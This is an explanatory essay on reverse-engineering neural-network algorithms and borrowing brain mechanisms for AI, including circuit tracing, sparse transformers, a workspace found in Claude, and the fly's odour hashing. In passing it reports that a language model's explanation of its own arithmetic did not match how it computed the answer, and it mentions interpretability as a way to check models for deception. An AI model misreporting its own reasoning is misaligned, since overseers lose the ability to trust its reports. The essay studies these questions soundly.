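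The Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two inputs. This point is inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can read off the answer by working out which pair of opposite "slices" the point is in. Its scores are

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two inputs get further apart on the circle. In the small case above, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2, and in both cases the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre and a single circle can't distinguish their sums.

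The researchers tested this by removing all but one circle from the Pizza network, which cut its accuracy to 33%. With three circles it reached 91%, and the standard network reached 100%. When they isolated each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which a researcher who considered only the Clock might have accepted.

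Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they reanalysed networks that Zhong's group had released. If the Clock network had added the angles before its layer of ordinary units, the inputs to those units should have formed a circle. They formed a filled disc instead, as in the Pizza network, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of their variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

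*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes one description that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For instance, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap most strongly at the correct answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of P, a result the researchers confirmed for many values of P.

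Some of this disagreement is about how finely to describe an algorithm, but the circle and the disc are different intermediate results, so at most one of them can be right for a given network. The reanalysis is convincing about that step, but it doesn't obviously explain why the scores of Zhong's two networks depended so differently on the distance between the inputs. Either formula works as a program, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to add. But researchers had every weight of a one-layer network that does addition and still disagree about its middle step, which should temper hopes of reading an algorithm off a larger system.

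### Tracing a language model

Language models are far larger, and nobody can write down their task as an equation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced Anthropic's method, the attribution graph. They replaced the model's layers of ordinary units with a trained substitute built from features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then traced which features activated which others on the way to the output. They began with an 18-layer model, and Anthropic has since applied the method to its commercial models.

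Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that their published examples were successes. Even a successful graph covers only part of what the model did. Anthropic (2025) released the tools for openly available models and again cautioned that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model takes.

Interpretability researchers at OpenAI have described several gaps in these graphs. The graphs don't fully explain why the model attended to one token and not another, though later work has made some progress. The general connections between features are noisy, so researchers have to make a separate graph for each prompt. And because the graph describes a trained substitute for the model, some of its structure may come from the substitute and not from the model.

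The second gap matters most for copying. A graph for one prompt is like one row of the exclusive-or table with the active units marked. To rebuild the circuit, an engineer needs the rule that covers every row, and has to infer it from many graphs. Asking the model how it did something is no substitute, because earlier work at Anthropic found that when a language model adds two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it got the answer.

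One reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of the Anthropic work, gave a fair assessment. The reader thought researchers might still only be able to say that a cluster of features roughly corresponds to one kind of thing, but was persuaded that the features were real and said the study of addition gave true insight into the model's algorithms.

### Networks with few connections

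Another approach is to train a network to be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations at once.

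They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while still leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks of similar overall ability. Deleting only these circuits from the full network badly damaged its performance, so they were both necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

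The circuit that closes quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find where the quotation opened and copies the second unit's value to the current position. The sign of that value determines which mark the network writes. This description is complete, and a programmer could reproduce the algorithm in a few lines of code.

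Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It has a detector for opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. An average is a bad way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average, 0.05, as one among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would leave out the second bracket after a very long nested list, and that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment would make it write one too many. Both predictions were right for the complete network. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

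The account predicted errors that nobody had looked for, which is the same kind of evidence that the tests on fly circuits provided. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary networks.

However, sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers chose circuits that looked simple to interpret by hand, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit was already less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its parts, including a few that the simple account leaves out, had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41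 for the quotation mark circuit.

### A workspace in a language model

Some researchers at Anthropic started from a theory of the brain instead. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processes that work outside awareness, and a shared "global workspace" that makes a small amount of information available to all of them. People can report what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it.

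Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity h would alter the activity at the last layer, now or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

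Multiplying the current activity by J, and then by the model's own output weights, ranks the words that this activity tends to make the model say at some point. Each word has its own pattern of activity. The J-space consists of combinations of a few such patterns, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

When the researchers told the model to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was strong just before it answered "Soccer". Replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". To check whether the J-space was special, they split the model's full representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the outside part held about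 93% of the original variation. This is a little less impressive than it sounds because, as the researchers point out, the method picked out the J-space by its effect on words.

The tests on reasoning are harder to explain that way. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space. In another test, the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and that the country's old currency was the franc, but it continued the passage in Spanish. So the model uses the J-space to answer questions about the language, but evidently not to write in it.

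Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory of how neurons could form such a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark and suggest further tests, some of which Gurnee's group ran. In one, the model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and then had to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's pattern from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but when the model was supposed to name something else, it wrongly named the concept about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back habitual responses.

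They also list several differences. They expect the brain's workspace to depend on dedicated neurons with long axons, while the J-space consists of overlapping patterns in the same units that do everything else. Loops between brain regions sustain the workspace's contents, whereas a transformer's activity passes through its layers once per token. Each token it writes does, however, become part of its next input. Information also enters the human workspace abruptly or not at all. The model's later layers settle quickly on one reading of an ambiguous input, but nobody has yet shown the same sharp threshold there.

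Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions and some of its structure, and that seems right. In Marr's terms, the model and the brain may solve the same problem, perhaps with some of the same steps, but with different parts. None of the tests show that information enters the J-space the way it enters the brain's workspace, and not all neuroscientists accept that the brain has one. The model also learned from text by people who constantly report their thoughts, which could explain part of the resemblance. Finding the same structure in a network trained on something other than human language would be stronger evidence that it is a general solution.

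This work gives engineers a reason to expect a shared workspace to be useful, since one appeared without anyone designing it. They cannot yet rebuild the circuit, because the lens shows what is in the workspace but not how the network selects its contents.

### How far to trust an explanation

The small exclusive-or network described earlier had 85 working circuits, each with hundreds of possible readings on average. Méloux and colleagues suggest two ways to respond. Researchers could stop expecting a single right answer and ask only that an explanation let them predict or change the network's behaviour. Or they could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

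The better response depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants a circuit for exclusive-or can use any of the 85. A biologist who wants to know which steps the original takes can't accept just any explanation that fits the tests. Someone checking a language model for deception can't either, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far may differ on an input that nobody has tried.

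Some people doubt the whole enterprise. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott titled a 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, both interpretability researchers, argued that year that methods based on a network's activity "may be doomed". Bushnaq has since worked on splitting up the network's weights instead. Even Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

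In response to this worry, the researchers suggest two less ambitious goals. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for circuits that recur in ordinary models. The other is to explain a leading model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those that involve deception. The bracket circuit gives this plan some support, since a weakness found in a readable network also appeared in ordinary ones. But this is only one case, and counting brackets is much simpler than deception.

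### Writing the algorithm back

A good test of an extracted algorithm is to put it back into the network and see whether the network still works. Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition, one part at a time. They replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 units with simple formulas of sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%. When they kept only the terms that the algorithm uses, the loss fell by 77%. Replacing the final scores with the cosine formula cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value. These last two changes presumably lowered the loss because they left out remnants that the network had not cleaned up.

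Engineers can also write the weights from scratch, without any training. McCracken and colleagues describe a network that Andrey Gromov constructed by formula for the same task, whose units square their input. One unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed angles. Squaring this produces, among other terms, cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ), which contains the sum. With many units at different angles and suitable output weights, the unwanted terms cancel and leave the score cos(w(a+b−c)).

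Engineers can also build in only part of what researchers learned. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes transformers designed either to keep their numbers on a bounded geometric surface or to treat the two inputs symmetrically. These designs were meant to make memorising harder, so that the network would learn the rotation method without the long delay. This is closer to how an engineer would use a finding about the brain, because the design supplies the general form and training fills in the details.

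In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on language tasks under constraints that let them convert the finished network into a readable program. Gurnee and colleagues used their own finding to change a model's behaviour without extracting a program. They trained the model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new contents from its J-space largely reversed the improvement.

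Researchers have made less progress in moving a circuit from one model to another. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each network's activity into the other's. In the sparse network, they changed the activity of the unit that records the type of quotation mark so that it indicated a single mark instead of a double one, then translated this change into the ordinary network. The ordinary network became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments transferred a change in activity and relied on the ordinary network's own circuit to act on it, so they did not give that network a new ability. They also required training the sparse network to match that particular ordinary network.

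## Putting a biological mechanism into an AI system

To give a system an ability it lacks, an engineer has to build the borrowed mechanism into it and then check that the system is better as a result. OpenAI's bridges did not add an ability in this way. Engineers have often built borrowed mechanisms into systems since the 1980s, but they have less often checked whether the mechanisms helped. Careful checks have sometimes shown that the gain came from a part that had little to do with the brain.

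### Measuring what a borrowed part adds

An engineer can build a mechanism into an AI system as a rule about which units connect, a replacement for one layer, a set of starting weights or a change in the training procedure. In each case, the engineer needs a comparison system without the mechanism that has about as many parameters, learns from the same data and uses as much computation. The comparison system should also get as much tuning (trial-and-error search for good settings). People often neglect this, because an inventor may spend months adjusting the new system and an afternoon on the comparison system. Suppose the new system scores 80% and the comparison system scores 70% with standard settings. If a week of tuning would raise the comparison system's score to 78%, the mechanism adds 2 points, not 10.

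The engineer should then replace the borrowed part with an ordinary one of the same size and retrain the system from scratch. Switching the part off in a trained system is a worse test, because the rest of the system has learned to rely on it and almost any part would look essential. Retraining with the replacement shows whether the borrowed part helps, but to test whether its biological details help, the engineer has to swap in a scrambled or simplified version, as Jin and colleagues did with their fly-connectome walking controller.

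The scrambled version needs its own training too. Fully rewired versions of the fly's head-direction circuit failed in Liu's model, which had few adjustable values. A pilot experiment for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) also let training adjust gains for individual neurons or cell types, and networks with 70% of their connections moved then held a heading for 40 time steps as well as the real wiring did.

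### Convolution and replay

Convolution is probably the most successful idea that AI has taken from neuroscience. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats. They found cells that respond to an edge at one angle in one small patch of the view, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a larger patch. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternates layers of units modeled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained similar networks from 1989 by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network and adjusts every weight to reduce it. In 2012 a large convolutional network got about 15% of the images wrong in the field's main contest, against 26% for the runner-up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), a simplified version of Hubel and Wiesel's model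 is still at the core of networks that identify objects.

Convolution roughly copies an algorithm from the cat's visual cortex, with an important engineering addition, weight sharing. Suppose a layer takes in an image of 32 by 32 points and produces an output for each point. If every output can depend on every input, the layer needs 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. If each output depends only on the nine points around it, as in the cortex, the layer needs about 9,200. A convolutional layer also uses the same nine weights at every point, so it needs only nine. The brain has no known way of sharing weights like this, since each synapse is a separate physical object. Roman Pogodin and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks with local connections but no shared weights did much worse than convolutional ones.

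The convolutional network's advantage also depended on scale. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a transformer on image recognition, with very little knowledge about images built into it. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues found that convolutional networks could match such transformers when both were trained with similar amounts of computation and very large datasets. So with enough data, a network could do without the structure borrowed from biology, though keeping it did no obvious harm.

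When a rat rests or sleeps, place cells in its hippocampus fire again in sequences like those from its earlier runs, which is called replay. A reinforcement learning program can also store its experiences and train on them repeatedly. Long-Ji Lin introduced this method in 1992, mainly to get more use out of each experience. DeepMind researchers later used it in a network that learned 49 Atari games, and described the method as biologically inspired.

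In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a test of their game-playing system with and without replay. On Breakout, it scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without it. The system drew single moments at random from its memory, whereas the hippocampus mostly replays sequences. Random order helped because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order keeps overwriting what it learned earlier. A year later, Mnih and colleagues ran many copies of a game at once, which also gave the network varied experience. This newer system used no replay and did better than the earlier one. Engineers still use replay widely, but their versions are at most loosely inspired by the hippocampus.

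### The fly's odour tags

The fly's sense of smell gave engineers something much closer to a copied algorithm. Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, noticed that the fly's memory centre solves a problem that also arises in search engines. A search engine often has to find the stored items most similar to a new one without comparing it with every item. One solution is locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each item a short tag, calculated so that similar items tend to get similar tags. The fly also needs similar tags for similar smells, so that what it learns about one orange applies to the next.

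The fly's circuit makes a tag in three steps. About 50 types of smell receptor feed 50 channels, which first adjust their activity so that the average is about the same for faint and strong smells. Each of about 2,000 Kenyon cells then adds up the activity of roughly six channels, chosen more or less at random. Finally, a large inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells, and the cells still active are the tag.

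A small version with invented numbers has five channels and eight cells. Each cell adds the values of two channels, and the two most active cells form the tag. Orange gives channel values of (6, 5, 1, 2, 1), which average 3. A strong mandarin smell gives (10, 10, 2, 6, 2), which the first step halves to (5, 5, 1, 3, 1) so that the average is also 3. Vinegar gives (1, 2, 6, 1, 5).

| Cell | Channels it adds | Orange | Mandarin | Vinegar |
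|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | **11** | **10** | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | **8** | **8** | 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | **8** |
| 4 | 2 and 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 2 | **11** |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 and 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 and 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Orange and mandarin both get the tag {1, 2}, and vinegar gets {3, 5}. The fly's circuit expands the input and then keeps very little of it. Conventional hashing does nearly the opposite. It multiplies every input by a random number, adds up the products, and repeats this only a few times, so the result is shorter than the input. The fly's larger layer makes subtle differences between inputs easier to detect. Liqun Luo, a neurobiologist at Stanford, includes such expansion among the circuit designs that AI researchers could use more, according to Stanford HAI's *Modeling AI on the Language of Brain Circuits and Architecture*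 (2021).

Dasgupta and colleagues compared the fly's method with conventional hashing on collections of image and word data, with equal amounts of arithmetic and the same number of nonzero values in each tag. The fly's method found true neighbours more accurately, especially when the tags were short. When they changed one step at a time, they found that adding a few inputs worked about as well as conventional hashing's random multiplication of all of them, and took far less computation. Keeping the most active cells mattered more. On one image collection with four-value tags, the score was about 32%, against 18% when they kept cells at random. The tag sizes don't match exactly, though, because the fly's tag also has to record which cells are active.

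The algorithm has influenced research more than it has influenced search systems. In 2020 Chaitanya Ryali and colleagues got better results by learning the connections from the data while keeping the expansion and the competition between cells. Large search systems now mostly use other methods, such as graphs that link each item to its near neighbours. Dasgupta's group had compared the fly's method only with hashing that doesn't adapt to the data, and stronger methods already existed. The algorithm is still one of the clearest examples of AI copying a neural mechanism, because each step corresponds to something physiologists had measured. Liu later found that scrambling the inputs to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference in his model, which also fits an algorithm that chooses those inputs at random.

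### A visual cortex for a classifier, and a worm for a car

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of standard image classifiers with a model of the monkey's primary visual cortex, which stayed fixed while the later layers were trained. Its filters respond to striped patches whose angles, sizes and spacings follow the distributions that physiologists had recorded. Some units respond to a pattern in one exact position, and others tolerate small shifts. The model also adds noise that grows with a unit's activity, as in real neurons. It is a part-for-part copy in a statistical sense, since the population of units resembles a monkey's neurons but no unit stands for a particular neuron.

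The aim was to make image classifiers more robust. Ordinary classifiers fail on images with blur or static, and on images that someone has altered imperceptibly to fool them. On a combined test of such disturbances, the new classifiers did 18% better than the originals and 3% better than the best existing defence, but they lost about four percentage points on undisturbed images. When the researchers removed one component at a time, they found that the noise mattered most against deliberate attacks. Engineers already knew that random noise helps there, so some of the benefit was probably available without copying anything from a monkey's brain. The usual defence is still to include altered images in the training data.

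The worm *C. elegans* inspired some very small controllers. In 2020 Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and colleagues took the wiring of the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch, retrained its parameters and used it to park a small robot. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* describes the same group's better-known system, which kept a car in its lane with 19 neurons and 253 synapses. This system is less faithful to the worm, because it keeps the circuit's four layers but uses a random procedure to choose the connections between neurons. A convolutional network processed the camera image first, so the 19 neurons did not drive the car by themselves.

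The group's other borrowing was a type of neuron whose speed depends on its input:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

where x is the neuron's state, f is a learned function of its inputs and state, and τ and A are constants. The neuron settles with a time constant of 1/(1/τ + f). If τ is one second, it takes about a second to respond when f is 0, but a fifth of a second when f is 4. The car's controller coped better with a noisy camera than larger standard networks did, and in 2023 the group reported similar results for drones. Some of the researchers founded a company, Liquid AI. The language models it released in 2025 consist mostly of short convolutions and attention layers, which owe very little to a worm.

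### Starting a network from mouse data

Using data from the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, researchers can try to borrow from measured neurons instead of from a general idea about the brain. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) built recurrent networks in which each unit stands for one excitatory neuron from the mouse. The main set had 312 units. They set the starting weights by multiplying random positive numbers by two measures of how closely each pair of neurons had fired together while the mouse watched films. During training, they penalised connections between neurons that were far apart in the real tissue. Most versions also took account of communicability, how easily signals can pass between two units by any route.

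They trained eleven versions, 20 times each, on three short tasks. In one, the network sees a goal and picks the direction towards it. In another, it judges which of two noisy signals is stronger. In the last, it has to briefly remember a "go" or "no-go" signal. The table shows the average accuracy of some of the versions.

| Network | Goal task | Noisy signals | Go or no-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.63 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
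| Real positions, standard starting weights | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Real positions, starting weights from activity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the starting weights permuted | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the starting weights resampled | 0.65 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Full version, which also uses the measured synapses | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The gains over the plain network are large, but the plain network seems to be a weak baseline. It did no better than chance on a task that requires remembering one of two signals for about 15 steps, which a network with 312 recurrent units should be able to do. Shakiba and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty in pilot experiments and used the same value for every version. In the other versions, the penalty multiplies each weight by a distance that is usually less than 1, so the same setting probably penalised the plain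 network more heavily. Liu warned about this kind of shared tuning, and a plain network tuned separately might do much better.

The controls also show that the benefit did not come from the wiring. Only four of the eleven versions, including the full one, use the measured synapses, which set a target for the overall spread of communicability but don't determine any individual weight. Statistical tests found no reliable benefit from using the synapses. The neurons' real positions helped networks with standard starting weights, but made no significant difference when the starting weights came from activity.

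Permuting the starting weights did no harm, so it didn't matter which weight went with which neuron's position. But drawing new weights from the same distribution ruined the networks. These results are hard to reconcile if the permutation scrambled the weights completely, because that would also have destroyed any pattern among them. Perhaps it moved whole neurons and kept their weights to one another intact. If so, something in the pattern of shared activity helps, and an engineer might be able to produce it without mouse data. The experiment lacks an obvious control, which is a network that starts from patterned weights of the same size, generated by a simple formula.

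The same map also shows two distinct types of excitatory synapse in mice, and Allen Institute researchers Denis Turcu and Stefan Mihalas suspect that the types correspond to two ways of learning. Their model can switch between backpropagation and Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when both of its neurons are active together. As of May 2026, they had not released any results.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

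The best-tested recent claim for a brain-inspired design concerns a small network for solving puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a system with 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle. They based it on the observation that higher areas of the brain work more slowly than lower ones. A fast module updates its state several times, and a slow module then updates once:

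fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle), repeated T times

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state)

After several such cycles, the system produces an answer. It can then feed its states back in and try again, up to 16 times. During training it gets a correction after every attempt, and it learns when to stop.

The system scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a test in which a solver must work out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues also reported that their design scored more than twice as high as an ordinary transformer of the same size. However, that comparison tested two additions at once, the fast and slow modules and the loop that decides whether to try again.

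*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, examines how much the fast and slow modules contribute to HRM's score. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version of the test and 2% on those from the harder second version. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. Without tuning, this version scored within about 5 points of the original on the public puzzles. The original used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

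The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second attempt during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight attempts doubled it. The loop worked mainly by improving training. A network trained with 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher on its first attempt than a network trained with one.

ARC Prize found other causes unrelated to the design. The system scored 41% with the full training set and 31% when it trained only on the example pairs from the 400 test puzzles, without 560 other puzzles. Most of its performance therefore came from learning those particular puzzles. Its performance also depended on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them, although 300 copies of each worked almost as well as the 1,000 its makers used.

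Two months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) removed the biological reasoning altogether in *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network that keeps a current answer and working notes, improves the notes several times and then revises the answer. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second, and the paper won first place in ARC Prize's paper awards. She also put back features of the older design one at a time and tested each version on very hard Sudoku puzzles.

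| System | Puzzles solved | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% | 27 million |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% | 5 million |
| Tiny model with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% | 10 million |
| Tiny model with the one-step training shortcut | 56.5% | 5 million |

The shortcut in the last row traces errors back through only the final update of each module. Wang and colleagues recommended it partly because the brain is unlikely to trace errors back through a long history. On this test, the shortcut lowered the score by about 31 points.

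The model's makers had also given a biological reason for the outer loop, citing feedback connections and the rhythms that affect when the brain learns. But they had such a reason for nearly every part, including the ones that contributed little or did harm, so resemblance to the brain did not predict which parts would work. Repeated refinement had also been used in AI before. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, had a similar loop.

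*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes most of the gains to repetition rather than hierarchy. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a transformer that repeats its steps but has no fast and slow modules solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than the hierarchical model. They also interfered with each of the hierarchical model's modules separately. In Sudoku, the slow module held the developing solution, and freezing the fast one hardly mattered. In mazes, the fast module held most of the developing route. Replacing its state with one from another maze cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, while doing the same to the slow module had little effect until the end. The modules therefore don't have the fixed roles of planner and worker that the analogy with the brain suggests.

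The smaller model needs the same scrutiny. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of its score comes from the design and how much from extra computation at test time or knowledge specific to the puzzles. General-purpose language models have since scored far higher than either system on ARC-AGI, though they are vastly larger.

### The case against copying

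Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would have predicted that last result. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that the most effective methods in AI have been general ones that improve as computers get faster. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and systems that relied on search and learning overtook theirs. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover things for itself.

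Today's leading systems mostly fit this pattern. Their makers scaled up transformers, which came from work on translation, not neuroscience. Backpropagation wasn't directly based on neuroscience either. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* predicts that AI will keep moving away from the brain, and notes that transformers have no internal dynamics and no way to tell time.

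But Sutton's bitter lesson is compatible with some borrowing from biology. He accepted convolution as one of the few things that modern vision systems build in, and he expects machines to learn from experience, as animals do. In a 2025 interview, he doubted that large language models were a good example of his lesson, because they learn mainly from what people have written. His argument is weaker against copying a way of learning than against copying the contents of a brain, such as a detector for a particular shape, which a network can learn for itself.

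Researchers who look to the brain usually reply that scaling uses a lot of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University told Quanta Magazine that no artificial network could run on so little. Over 20 years, that comes to about 3.5 megawatt-hours. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 had taken about 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much, and later models have used far more. But this comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because millions of people can use one trained model, while every brain has to learn for itself. It is also unclear whether to count the evolution that prepared the brain to learn. And much of the brain's efficiency comes from its hardware, so an algorithm taken from it may save no energy on an ordinary chip.

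A better argument for copying biology is that people learn language from far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while leading language models train on trillions. Children also see, touch and act, but that doesn't obviously explain a gap of more than ten thousand times. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. In its first year, many entrants tried presenting easier material first, as people often do with children, but this mostly gained them little. The best entries used improved transformers.

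A copied front end has measurably improved robustness, but scaling has helped too. On pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin, most older networks identified the animal by its outline only 20% to 30% of the time. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a transformer with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

Some biological details seem to help small networks. Ramaswamy's group reported in preliminary work that artificial neurons learn better when they fire at different rates. But he also warned that too much detail uses too much computing power, and that researchers have yet to find the right amount. MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery* describes a model with a different purpose, which learned to sort patterns of dots much as laboratory animals did, with the same erratic progress.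 This is valuable to neuroscientists, but an engineer would want to know whether an ordinary network learns the task faster, and the article doesn't compare the two.

### A comparison that would decide

Each side can cite results at a single scale, but their disagreement is about what happens as systems grow. Researchers would have to train a system with the borrowed mechanism and a well-tuned conventional one at many sizes, then compare how quickly they improve. For many networks, the error falls roughly as

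error = A / Cᵅ

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants. If the mechanism reduces A by 5% and doesn't change α, the conventional system needs (1/0.95)^(1/α) times as much computation to catch up. With α at 0.05, about the value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported for language models in 2020, that is 2.8 times as much at every scale. A mechanism that did this would be well worth copying, however large AI systems become.

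If the mechanism reduces A but also reduces α, it helps small systems and holds back large ones, which would support Sutton's view. If it increases α, its advantage grows with scale, and the strongest version of the neuroscientists' claim would be correct. The same test works with the amount of training data or the measured electricity use in place of C. To test robustness, researchers should use disturbances that neither team knew about when designing its system.

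A third system should have a simplified or scrambled version of the mechanism and be tuned separately. If it improves as quickly as the system with the full mechanism, the useful part is an idea that engineers can state without the biology. The existing studies cover too small a range to show this. The networks built from mouse data had between 70 and 312 units, and on the go or no-go task the plain network performed at chance at every size.

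## Copying the brain circuits behind motives and social feeling

Engineers borrowed convolution, replay and the fly's odour tags to give machines new abilities. Some AI safety researchers would rather copy the circuits behind human motives, especially those that lead people to care about one another. A very capable AI system could still pursue goals its makers never intended. People are flexible learners too, yet most come to care about at least some other people, and these researchers want to know how the brain produces that care.

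### A learner with a built-in teacher

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts life with largely random connections and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of its circuits. It runs reflexes and supplies the drives and reward signals that make food good when an animal is hungry and make pain bad.

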